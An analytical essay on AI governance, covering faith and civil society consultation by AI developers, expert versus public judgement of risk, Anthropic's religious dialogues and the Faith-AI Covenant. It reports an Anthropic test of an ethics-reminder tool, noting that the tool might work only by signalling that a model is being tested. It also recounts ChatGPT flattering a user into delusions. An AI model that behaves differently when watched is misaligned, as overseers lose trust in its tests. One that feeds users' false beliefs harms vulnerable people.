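Velasco and colleagues, writing mainly about states, warn in their plan for the AI summits that a large and varied group can lose focus and struggle to agree. They propose a core track on advanced AI for a small group of leading countries, perhaps with the main companies as observers, and a second track where a wider range of participants would discuss how AI can serve the public.

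The worry is reasonable where everyone must approve a text, because each new participant can object to a sentence and negotiators often respond by making it vaguer. It applies much less to consultation, where an organiser can read a hundred submissions without needing their authors to agree. A small group may not be impartial either, since the companies in the proposed core track would be discussing rules for themselves.

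The need for secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A report on how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could help someone make one, and the details of an unrepaired security flaw are useful to attackers. The more organisations receive such a report, the more likely it is to leak. But not everyone needs the same access. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* describes several intermediate arrangements, including access rights for regulators, controlled access for researchers, and duties to disclose a system's limitations and harms. A regulator could read the dangerous details and publish only that a test had failed, the date, and what the company did next, which would still be useful to a charity. Without some outside check, the company decides what is too dangerous to reveal, and it may be tempted to withhold information because it is embarrassing.

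Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, makes a broader argument in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), where he opposes the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation duplicates existing structures of government, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral oversights of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt the demand. Lack of expertise is only a small part of his case. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, a partly sympathetic reply, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) list less accurate judgements among the drawbacks he identifies, after the money and time that participation takes.

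Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic rather than leave AI to the companies. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, a 2025 paper that also raises concerns about the burden on citizens, favours indirect democratic oversight. Some supporters of participation partly agree. *Power to the People?* (2022) concedes that democratic institutions and laws are better suited to settling some decisions and values. On this view, a public agency with its own specialists would test the models, and voters would control the agency through the people they elect.

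But such an agency needs legal powers. Himmelreich's objection about duplication assumes that governments already have structures that can do the job. The United States still has no federal law that binds frontier developers, so outside groups there have no binding federal oversight to duplicate. His objection would be considerably stronger if an agency with real powers existed.

He also thinks participation is burdensome enough to need a special justification, such as coercion or pervasive effects on people's lives, and that AI does not provide one. In his view, AI coerces people only in areas such as the courts, where institutions already coerce them, and existing social structures, rather than AI, cause the pervasive effects. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people cannot opt out of AI once hospitals, banks and courts depend on it, and that designers build values into a system when they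 decide what counts as "fair". A simpler reply is that the gravest frontier risks, such as an attack made possible by a model, could kill people who never used the model or agreed to anything.

The argument was still going on in 2025, when Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues published *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They identify eight common sceptical arguments that they regard as misconceptions, but accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

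### Technical risk and acceptable risk

In the main reply to the specialists, critics accept most of the specialists' claims about expertise but distinguish technical risk from acceptable risk. Technical risk is a question of what will happen and how often, while acceptable risk, the level people are prepared to bear for a benefit, is a value judgement. *The urban right to AI* (2026) gives residents power over the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, without requiring them to set technical parameters, and leaves experts to work within those limits. The paper is about AI in streets and other public spaces, but the distinction does not depend on the kind of AI.

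In a hypothetical case, specialists study a new model and put the yearly chance that it enables an attack killing 10,000 people somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Multiplying that chance by the number killed gives between 0.1 and 10 expected deaths a year, a hundredfold range. Non-specialists cannot narrow that range, however wise they are, though more tests might, as might better information about who would want to carry out such an attack.

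Asking more people to judge a technical risk would not make the answer more reliable. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses Condorcet's jury theorem, which people sometimes use to argue for the wisdom of crowds. If each voter is more likely than not to choose the correct one of two answers, and they judge independently, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be correct. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. On the chance of a biological attack, most people would be guessing, and many would have seen the same alarming news story, which would make their judgements less independent.

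Suppose the model would also save three lives a year by speeding up medical research. At the bottom of the range it saves many more people than it is expected to kill, and at the top the reverse is true. Better measurement would help, but would not settle everything. Even if specialists knew that the chance was exactly 1 in 10,000, or one expected death a year, almost every year would pass without an attack, but in some year 10,000 people might die in a single city. Some people think this is much worse than the same number of deaths spread over centuries, because it could destroy a whole community. Others count every life equally. The patients who benefit may also live in a different country from the people at risk, and the company earns money whether or not an attack happens.

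Specialists in biology or machine learning have no special authority on whether the benefit justifies the risk, or on who should bear it. Moral philosophers might, and Steingrüber and Baum take this possibility seriously. But they point out that reasonable people and rival moral theories disagree, even about whether moral questions have a single right answer. So nobody can prove that a moral expert's answer is correct, and supporters of democracy try to make up for this by giving the affected people a say. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that either experts or the public will be enough alone, and lean towards combining them.

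### Where the two questions mix

In practice the two questions are hard to separate. A minister deciding about the model in the example will probably receive a summary with a single figure. The midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 10,000, which gives one expected death a year. Averaging the two ends of the range instead gives about five. If the model saves three lives, it passes on the first figure but fails on the second. Both calculations are defensible, so the specialist who chose between them may in effect have made the minister's decision.

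Specialists make other choices of this kind before they have any results. They decide which dangers to test for, in which languages, and how much damage counts as a catastrophe. If they count only attacks that kill at least 10,000 people, they will leave out one that kills 2,000 or drives a small minority from its homes. They also decide how strong the evidence must be before they raise an alarm. A lower threshold causes more needless delays but misses fewer dangers. Specialists can use technical knowledge to estimate how many of each to expect, but not to decide how many needless delays are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger. An essay from Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, argues that civil society should resist companies' efforts to present such decisions as purely technical.

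People who weigh values also need to understand the facts. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 sounds small, but over thirty years it is about 3%. A church council would probably reject the model in the example if it heard only "10,000 deaths", and might approve it without much thought if it heard only "1 in 100,000". The council might also think it could only approve or block the release, when the company could have released the model with its most dangerous biological knowledge removed. Someone has to tell the council which options exist, and the council has to be able to recognise when the list is incomplete.

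This weakens the division of labour, though perhaps less than it first appears. Choosing which harms to look for involves values, but measuring how often a model gives a dangerous answer is technical work. Outsiders can question the choices before testing starts and ask to see the full range of results and the assumptions behind it afterwards, without needing to adjust the measurements. Steingrüber and Baum mention a similar arrangement for setting an AI system's rules, in which the public supplies the relevant reasons and experts add any that the public has missed.

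### Questioning specialists without being one

Asking about assumptions requires some expertise. In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans described two relevant kinds. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, such as designing a test for dangerous biological knowledge. People with interactional expertise cannot do the work, but they understand it well enough to talk to specialists, follow their disagreements and ask questions that specialists have to take seriously. They usually acquire this expertise by talking with specialists over a long time, and reading alone is seldom enough.

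Collins himself was the best example. He had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing their research. In a 2006 test, he and a physicist answered the same questions about the field, and most of the physicists who compared the answers could not tell which were his.

Collins and Evans wanted to open technical debates to people who had relevant expertise but no formal qualifications, without widening participation indefinitely. Everyone has a right to take part in the political side of a decision, but they thought people should have to know something about the matter to take part in the technical side. A faith group could meet this demanding standard without a laboratory, but it would need at least one person who has spent years among people who test models and can tell the group when a company's answer is evasive. Training its whole membership would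 be unrealistic, and experiments with lay panels concern a lower standard, that of people who study a question for a few days.

### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

Specialists can also be ignorant of things that other people know well. The classic example comes from Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Heavy rain had carried radioactive caesium onto the hills, and in June the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected area. It expected the ban to last about three weeks but then extended it indefinitely, and the last restrictions on British farms ended only in 2012.

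The scientists had relied on what they knew about clay soils, which bind caesium and keep plants from absorbing it. The caesium stayed mobile in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, so the grass kept absorbing it and the sheep kept eating the grass. The scientists were slow to see that the findings about clay did not apply there, and they had given their forecast with far too much confidence.

The farmers understood hill farming. Officials advised them to keep their sheep on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but the farmers knew there was too little of it and that using it up would harm later seasons. One suggestion was to feed the sheep straw, but the farmers said the sheep would not eat it. In one trial, scientists spread a caesium-binding clay on plots of land and fenced sheep inside them. The farmers warned that hill sheep used to roaming would do badly in pens, which would spoil the results.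 The scientists later abandoned the trial for much the same reason the farmers had given.

Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination had come from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site where there had been a serious fire in 1957. Officials said they could distinguish the Chernobyl caesium from older material. Later measurements indicated that about half of the caesium was older, from sources that included the fire and weapons tests. The farmers could not have measured this themselves, but they judged the officials by the industry's past secrecy and had good reason not to accept their assurance.

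Collins and Evans, who drew on this case, thought it showed that the farmers were experts on sheep and hill land without formal qualifications, not that ordinary people are as good as scientists at science. The scientists did not understand enough about farming to use what the farmers told them. A developer may make the same mistake when it assumes that people will use a chatbot the way its testers did. A teacher, a hospice chaplain or a disability charity may know that the assumption is wrong, because they know who will use the chatbot and in what state of mind.

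The comparison works less well for the rarest and most serious risks. The farmers had spent their lives with the same animals on the same hills, but companies replace frontier models every few months, and no community has long experience of an AI-enabled biological attack. Even the people who train the models find them partly mysterious, as Olah admitted at the Vatican. The farmers corrected the scientists on how farming worked, but they did not know how caesium behaved in peat, and scientists had to work that out.

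People in the farmers' position may also be harder to find when a technology is not tied to one place or trade. *A tale of two controversies*, a 2026 study of disputes over AI, observed a shift with generative AI from "deep" controversies to "wide" ones. It leaves open whether the shift will last, since incidents could over time tie the new systems to the particular settings where they occur. Local knowledge would then become more useful, but mainly for harms that had already begun to appear.

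### Who the objection excludes

The objection rules out letting a faith or civil society group certify a model as safe, or vote on how likely an attack is, if its only qualification is moral standing or closeness to some earlier harm. Dietrich Werner, president of the ethics network Globethics, seems to accept this limit. According to Ecumenical News, he wrote that the Catholic Church enters the debate as a "civilisational voice" rather than a technical actor.

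A watchdog that wants to dispute a test result needs its own specialists, on staff or on loan from a university. It can manage without them when checking whether a company published its results on time, kept its promises or changed its rules just before they applied. The farmers' well-founded distrust of the officials concerned this kind of conduct.

The objection does not affect the role of early witnesses, who only report what has happened. Moral advisers also keep their role if someone has explained the facts to them and they can see the range of risk estimates rather than a single reassuring figure. Representatives with a mandate from affected people cannot narrow that range, but they still have a claim to help decide whether the risk is acceptable and who should bear it. A company's engineers have no such mandate, so the objection does not entitle them to settle those questions alone.

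## The case that consultation gives companies cover

A company can accept that its engineers have no special authority over questions of value, invite clergy and philosophers to discuss them, and then do what it had already planned. Critics of consultation suspect this usually happens. They think developers gain a reputation for listening while keeping control of every decision, and that the meetings draw attention away from more important questions. In 2026, Anthropic's talks with religious thinkers and a series of meetings called the Faith-AI Covenant gave critics and supporters real cases to argue about.

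### Anthropic's dialogues

In late March 2026 about 15 Christian thinkers met Anthropic to discuss how its chatbot, Claude, should behave. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, they were there to help refine the constitution that Anthropic uses to train the model. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part, understood that the company could not write a rule for every situation and wanted to give the model a general disposition towards good behaviour. Religions have long experience of trying to do that with people.

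Anthropic asked for names, and Green was invited through a friend of a friend. Greg Cootsona, who runs AI and Faith, a group that advises technology companies on ethics, got an email. Many academic seminars are organised this way, but here the company and its acquaintances were choosing the company's advisers. Green recalled that some sessions were more awkward than others. He said everyone in his session was keen to listen, but there was also "a question of what do we do with this information".

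Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, attended one of Anthropic's meetings with Christians from several denominations. In *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion*, an October AP story in Business Standard, she recalls that staff explained the models in lay terms and the guests then responded. The questions ranged from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. Sullivan had talked to other technology companies and found Anthropic's interest in religion much more rigorous than theirs.

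The company then extended its consultation beyond Christianity. Scientific American describes a meeting in late April with participants from Judaism, Hinduism, Mormonism, Sikhism and the Greek Orthodox Church. This may have been the first Faith-AI Covenant meeting, held in New York at the end of April, which had a very similar guest list. On 19 May, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reported talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company did not name the groups or publish their advice. It planned to talk next to lawyers, psychologists, writers and civic institutions, and to move on to how AI affects work and the distribution of power.

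Anthropic also described an experiment that came out of the talks. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, the discussion kept returning to the way a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. To see whether a model could use something similar, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call it just before actions with serious consequences, often noting that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision-making steps, they found "markedly lower" rates of misaligned behaviour (roughly, acting against the values its developer intended) on several internal tests.

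This result comes from the company's own tests, and the post gives no figures. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from the pause. To find out, researchers could run the same tasks without the tool, with a tool that returned a neutral sentence, and with the real reminder. If the neutral sentence worked as well as the reminder, the ethical content would not be contributing to the effect. A reminder about ethics might also improve a model's behaviour only by acting as a cue that it is being tested.

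Even so, the experiment is the best public evidence that the talks changed anything at Anthropic. Outsiders discussed an idea, and the company tried it on a model. But the idea was a technique for getting Claude to behave as Anthropic already wanted. The evidence of influence would be stronger if the company had taken advice that went against its commercial interests, for example by delaying a release or dropping a profitable feature.

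### The Rome Call and the Faith-AI Covenant

Religious bodies and technology companies had signed a joint text on AI six years earlier. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020, and Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization signed it. The Call sets out principles of transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability and privacy. Dozens of universities and other companies have since joined, and in July 2024 the Vatican held a signing ceremony in Hiroshima with representatives of 11 religious traditions, as Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* reports. The G20 Interfaith Forum lists the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace among the signatories.

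The Rome Call has no inspectors, complaints procedure or penalties. A Vatican-linked foundation promotes it to people in the industry, but promoting it does not involve checking whether signatories comply. Its principles are broad enough that a company could commit to transparency and still withhold its test reports. A signatory that ignored the principles would risk some embarrassment if someone noticed.

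The Faith-AI Covenant is a more ambitious attempt at the same thing. Its organiser, the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, was founded in 2018, is based in Geneva, and works with religious leaders on extremism, human trafficking and child protection. Its main partner is Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who became a British minister for internet safety. She now runs Precognition, a firm that advises governments and companies on AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*.

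OpenAI and Anthropic sent people to the New York meeting. IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* lists many of the other participants, including the Catholic Archdiocese of Newark, the New York Board of Rabbis, the Sikh Coalition, the Hindu Temple Society of North America, a mosque, a Won Buddhist community, the Baha'i International Community and the World Council of Churches. A few secular groups, such as the Center for Humane Technology, also took part. The organisers planned further meetings in Beijing, Bengaluru, Nairobi, Paris and Singapore, and a final summit in Abu Dhabi, all in 2026.

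They have fallen behind that plan. Paris hosted a meeting in June and Nairobi hosted one on 13 October, which covered extremist recruitment in Swahili and Somali and the effects of AI on children. *سنغافورة تستضيف غداً الاجتماع الرابع لمبادرة "ميثاق بوصلة الإيمان والذكاء الاصطناعي"* (2026), a notice in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, announced the fourth meeting for 4 December in Singapore, so neither Beijing nor Bengaluru had hosted one by then. The Abu Dhabi launch has moved to 2027, according to WAM's *Faith-AI Covenant Nairobi Roundtable addresses human dignity, youth resilience, African voices* (2026).

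The organisers have also come to describe the covenant more modestly, or at least more precisely. In May, Shields hoped for a set of norms or principles that companies would abide by. By October, WAM was describing "principles and voluntary commitments". The organisers plan for a steering group to monitor some of the outcomes, which would improve on the Rome Call if the group could publish its findings. No public draft of the covenant is known.

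WAM is the state news agency of the United Arab Emirates, which has a part in the project. Dana Humaid Al Marzouqi, the Alliance's chief executive, said in Nairobi that the "Emirati example" of combining technological leadership with religious moderation had guided the Covenant from the start. The Emirates invest heavily in AI, so the Covenant could improve the government's reputation as well as the companies', and participants may find it awkward to criticise either.

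### Distraction, unasked questions and public relations

Rumman Chowdhury runs Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and was the US science envoy for AI under President Biden. In an AP story carried by The Indian Express, she said of the companies' approach to religious leaders, "At best it's a distraction". At worst, she thought, it diverted attention from "things that really matter", which The Decoder takes to be regulation, power and control over AI systems. She explained the companies' interest by saying that they had naively expected to find universal principles of ethics, discovered that there were none, and were now turning to religion for help with ambiguous cases. On this account, the companies may be sincere even if the consultation is a distraction.

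The meetings would distract from regulation only if they drew guests away from work on laws, or if lawmakers treated the meetings as a substitute for legislation. Chowdhury offered no evidence of either, and some organisations do both kinds of work. Humanists UK, for example, lobbies ministers and helps run a forum for dialogue.

The Covenant's organisers have given her argument some support, though. Shields told AP that "regulation can't keep up with this", and presented direct contact between faith leaders and developers as the remedy. She said that most of the people building AI want to do it right, and that religious leaders have long experience of protecting people's "moral safety". She has a point about the speed of legislation, and a developer could act on good advice the same day. But the Covenant isn't fast either, since its voluntary text will have taken at least eight months to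 produce by its launch in 2027.

Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that the meetings start from the assumption that companies will build these systems and focus on how to make the result good. Baker wants people to ask "whether we want to be building these things at all". *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, a paper by Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, supports this complaint. It argues that the assumptions in well-known statements of values for AI make some conversations about ethical design possible while shutting out alternatives. *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, in The New Atlantis, makes a similar complaint about American debates on technology in general, in which people let the technology set the direction and work out an ethics for it afterwards.

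Baker is right about the agendas. Anthropic's talks began with how to form Claude's character, a question that arises only once Anthropic has decided to make Claude. Shields said in Nairobi that the Covenant's purpose "is not to slow innovation". A bishop who thought that nobody should build the next generation of models could say so at either meeting, but nothing on the agenda would have required anyone to respond. It is less clear that a company should host that debate. Anthropic could decide to stop building, but it could not decide for its competitors or the public, and few people would trust a discussion it had organised about its own right to exist. Baker's question probably belongs in a parliament, and the fault is in presenting company meetings as if they covered it.

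Brian Boyd, who handles relations with American religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, is a milder critic than headlines about him suggest. He saw "some aspect of PR" in the companies' approach, after years in which they had broken "too many things and too many people". But he also thought they were belatedly recognising a moral obligation and that some of their staff were asking honest questions. Boyd's institute also courts churches and mosques, so he has his own interest in the matter.

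The suspicion is older than the religious meetings. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) reprinted an essay in which Rodrigo Ochigame accused large technology companies of using the idea of "ethical AI" to manipulate academia and so avoid regulation. Green rejects the charge in Anthropic's case. "It's not ethics washing", he told Scientific American, adding that religious thinkers would soon spot a fake and that the company would struggle to recover from the backlash. Sullivan's praise for the meetings supports Green's view. Both men could judge the staff they met at first hand, but Anthropic had invited them, and people rarely think that a meeting they attended was a sham.

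Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that it is worth trying to work out what executives really mean. She would look instead at what the companies do and at the incentives in their business model. This seems the better approach, because a company can consult sincerely and still use the consultation as cover. Its engineers can listen carefully to a rabbi while its communications department uses her visit to reassure a senator, and the rabbi would see only the meeting with the engineers.

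### Participation-washing and ordinary company practice

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues warned AI developers against "participation-washing". They distinguished three activities that people call participation. The first is work, as when internet users solve picture puzzles to prove that they are human and so label images for a company, often without knowing it. The second is consultation, in which designers ask people for their views at a few points in a project. The third, participation as a form of justice, requires a long relationship in which the people concerned gain some power over the result. An organiser is participation-washing when it does one of the first two and claims the credit due to the third.

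By this standard, consultation isn't washing if the company says plainly that it will listen and then decide. Anthropic was fairly careful about this. It wrote in May that it hoped the conversations "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviours it tests for, and did not say that its guests shared in any decision. The word "covenant" implies more, because it normally means a promise that binds both sides. If the Abu Dhabi text turns out to be a list of principles that companies can drop when they like, the charge of washing will fit the Covenant better than it fits Anthropic's dialogues.

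Neither case shows much about how AI companies usually treat outsiders. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, studied this by comparing official advice with company practice. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 bodies, including UN agencies, governments and charities, to find out why these bodies recommend involving the people an AI system affects. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, mostly about one real system each, and interviewed ten of them.

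Of the 29 bodies, 26 recommended involvement as a way to redistribute power over decisions, and the same number hoped it would help developers understand the setting in which people would use the system. Twenty-two mentioned spotting risks. The practitioners' most common reason for involving people, by contrast, was to understand their needs (58%), and 48% wanted to make the product easier to use. Only 11% wanted to give a say to the people the system affected.

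The choice of whom to involve followed the same pattern. Typical users took part in 58% of cases. About 36 of the 130 respondents said their system affected the general public, but only about five had involved the public. Around a third said their system affected people who did not use it, and 11% had involved such people. Kallina and colleagues found that developers were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it.

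Companies also brought in most outsiders late, to try a prototype or test its usability, after deciding what the product was for. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to decide a system's purpose. Eight said what they learned from outsiders could conflict with commercial interests. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and described management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

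The study included only ten interviews, and most participants were men based in Britain. They may also have been more interested in involving outsiders than their colleagues were, in which case ordinary practice is worse than the study found. The survey covered commercial AI in general, so it cannot establish what Anthropic or OpenAI does. Anthropic did better than the average respondent in one respect, because it consulted people about the model's values rather than its interface. But like the companies in the study, it did so after deciding what to build.

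Law seems to change this behaviour more than advice does. Only 28% of respondents said they involved people to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked it second among their reasons. This gives some support to Chowdhury's preference for regulation, because a company legally required to consult affected people can't stop when the publicity is no longer useful.

### Who speaks for a religion

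Even a developer that sincerely wants to learn from the world's religions and act on what it hears has to decide whom to ask and what to do when they disagree. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested one approach in 2025, when he said that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view".

Somebody has to choose the weights for such an average. If every person counts equally, Sikhs make up about 0.3% of the total and would hardly affect it. If every religion counts equally, a Sikh's view weighs many times more than a Catholic's, and someone must decide which movements qualify as religions. Some rules also cannot be averaged. Many Muslims believe that any interest on a loan is forbidden, while most other people accept a reasonable rate. Averaging 0% and 6% gives 3%, which still breaks the Muslim rule. But Altman's "or whatever" suggests he was not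 proposing a method. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has to give some answer, and the views of OpenAI's staff would be a worse default.

A more basic objection comes from Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, who told AP that companies tend to treat a religion as a rule book from which they can extract moral principles. That picture comes from religions built around scripture, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam. It distorts traditions whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics, and even in the scriptural religions it leaves out the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways in which people live their faith. Tomoko Masuzawa, a historian of the idea of world religions, adds that European scholars decided what counted as Buddhism and Hinduism. A company that invites one person from each "world religion" is unknowingly using those scholars' categories.

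Anthropic's approach avoids part of this objection. The company says it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview and is looking for ideas about how good character forms. That is a question about practice, and using a mentor as an external conscience is a practice rather than a rule. But a mentor knows the person, can see when they are making excuses, and is someone they may not want to disappoint. Anthropic's tool only returned a few lines of text. If it works, it does so without most of what Keane thinks matters in a religion, so Anthropic would have learned something about models but not much about religion.

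Al Marzouqi and Shields defend the extraction of moral reasoning more directly. They were answering the psychologist David DeSteno, who had argued that religion changes people through bodily practices such as fasting and communal prayer, which a machine cannot perform. They reply that nobody expects a machine to become virtuous like a monk, and that faith traditions matter to AI because they preserve centuries of moral reasoning. They are concerned with who determines the values in systems that billions of people use. This answers DeSteno well, but it does not address Keane's worry that the reasoning changes when it is separated from the life around it. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's independent Oversight Board, shares that worry. He says living traditions learn from each other slowly and organically, whereas AI tends to throw everything together and so "makes sense of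 none of it".

The Covenant also supports building a "verified, consensus-based body of religious knowledge", so that chatbots make fewer mistakes about doctrine. For the date of a festival this would be useful. On contested questions, such as whether women may lead prayers, a consensus would record what established authorities agree on and leave out the minority, who may include the believer asking the question. (Some religious groups are building tests of how well chatbots handle faith, as Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) describes, and these raise the same difficulty.)

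States also claim to speak for religions. In September 2024 the Saudi government's data and AI authority and an intergovernmental organisation of Muslim countries launched the charter discussed in *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026). The Emirates have their own favoured institutions and scholars. A developer in San Francisco looking for "the Muslim view" will find two Gulf governments willing to provide it, and may not hear from an Indonesian women's movement or a mosque in Detroit. Small and unwritten traditions are represented even less well. *Why faith leaders must be at the table shaping African values*, an opinion article in the Kenyan daily The Standard, complains that the data used to train AI models rarely covers African traditional religions adequately. These religions also have no central office that could send a delegate to a consultation.

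Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part in the New York meeting, said, "Religious communities see priorities differently". Priorities also differ within a single church. The organisers of a 2026 conference of Anglican colleges in Manila surveyed 30 college leaders from 12 countries beforehand. North Americans worried most about the environment and about whether AI threatened the nature of higher education. Leaders from the global South more often mentioned cost, infrastructure and equal access. Michael DeLashmutt, an American priest who spoke at the conference, reports these results in Religion News Service's *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila*. He also paraphrases a Kenyan colleague's remark that what looks like a shortcut to one person may be the only path open to another.

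The survey was very small, nearly half of the leaders came from India, and DeLashmutt calls North and South "blunt categories". Still, when he and his colleagues asked the leaders which values should guide them, human dignity ranked first, with wise stewardship close behind. Anglicans who share those values can disagree about whether a poor college should buy an AI tutor. A company that invited only one Anglican, probably from California, would record the shared values correctly but wouldn't learn about that disagreement.

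A company can reduce this problem, though not remove it, by inviting several people from each tradition, including dissenters and people who hold no office, and asking them where they disagree. It can also say that its guests spoke for themselves. Sullivan and Green seem to have gone to Anthropic as individual scholars, so they had no mandate and did not need one. The difficulty starts when a company or a journalist later describes such a meeting as "consulting Christianity".

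### Telling influence from display

Outsiders can ask whether the organiser published the advice it received, responded with reasons, and made any change traceable to that advice. They can also ask whether participants had any power to object. A consultation could fail one of these tests for a good reason, but if it fails all of them, outsiders have no grounds for believing that it had any influence.

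The other checks depend on publishing the advice, because outsiders can't tell whether a company followed advice they haven't seen. Anthropic has published one idea from its talks and a count of the groups. The New York meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This helps people speak frankly, but a participant who heard an OpenAI employee make a promise could not publicly hold OpenAI to it. A simple compromise would be to keep the conversation private and let the guests publish their own summary, including where they disagreed.

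Suppose several advisers tell a developer that its chatbot should never act as a confessor, because users in distress may take its reassurance for forgiveness. The developer might agree, or it might reply that many lonely users have nobody else and that it will add a suggestion to see a priest. Even the refusal would give the advisers reasons they could dispute, and it would be better evidence than a note of thanks that someone had thought about their advice. American federal agencies have to respond to significant comments when they make rules, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. A company has no such duty, but it could take one on voluntarily.

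Anthropic's constitution is public, so anyone can compare versions. A changed sentence would not prove influence by itself, since the company might have changed it anyway. The evidence would be much stronger if the people consulted had already published a request for that change, and stronger still if Anthropic had at first resisted it. A small change, such as a new line on how Claude discusses funerals, might help some people but would hardly show that outsiders had influenced how the company develops frontier models. Not every consultation should have to produce a change, because good advisers sometimes conclude that a plan is sound.

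Guests can have the power to object without having a veto. Green told a magazine that sessions were awkward and their purpose unclear, so Anthropic's guests evidently have some freedom to criticise in public. They could object more effectively if the company gave them notice of changes to the constitution and printed their dissent beside the final text. At present, a guest who objects too strongly may not be invited back.

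Religious bodies may have more leverage over the Covenant, because it will be worth little without their signatures. Before the Abu Dhabi launch, they could refuse to sign unless the text includes a complaints procedure and a steering group that can publish its findings without the companies' consent. They will lose most of that leverage once they sign.

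## Whether these groups notice harms first

Developers would have a good reason to listen to faith and civil society groups if those groups had a record of noticing harms before anyone else. The Commission's founders claimed such a record in 2023. Checking the claim requires knowing when outsiders gave a warning, what evidence they had, when the company or government admitted the problem, and what insiders already knew. A charity can warn of a problem years before it is officially admitted and still be repeating what the company's own staff had said in private.

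### Myanmar and Robodebt

In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian journalist, met a senior Facebook executive to describe the hate speech and fake pages spreading on the site in Myanmar, according to a 2018 Reuters investigation. She returned in March 2014 with someone from a Myanmar technology group. In 2015 David Madden, who had founded a technology centre in Yangon, told Facebook staff that their site could play the role radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. People in Myanmar could see the evidence in the posts themselves, but almost nobody at Facebook could read them. In early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for the company spoke Burmese.

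In 2017 an army campaign drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Facebook admitted in August 2018 that it had been too slow to act. Earlier that year its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said the company's systems detected messages urging Buddhists and Muslims to prepare for violence. Six Myanmar organisations replied that they had found the messages themselves and reported them by email, after the messages had circulated for three days.

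Myanmar is probably the best example of an early warning from civil society. Local groups had the language skills and contacts that Facebook lacked, and they repeated their warning for years before the worst violence.

The history of Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, is less simple. Officials took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she earned nothing. She could then receive a demand for money she did not owe.

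The government automated the scheme in 2016. By January 2017 recipients were collecting their stories online under #NotMyDebt, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wanted the scheme stopped. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a court case brought with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. Recipients were the first to feel the harm and showed what it did to people, but a royal commission later found that government lawyers had doubted the method's legality in 2014, before the scheme began.

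### Delusions linked to chatbots

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. The conversation moved on to the nature of mathematics, and the chatbot told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) recounts that he came to believe his discoveries could break encryption and that ChatGPT was sentient, and that he contacted authorities in two countries to warn them. He began to have doubts when nobody answered, and stopped believing the claims after he put them to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Brooks said he had no history of mental illness. That summer he told his story to The New York Times, and a man in upstate New York who was trying to free ChatGPT from OpenAI read the article and recognised himself in it.

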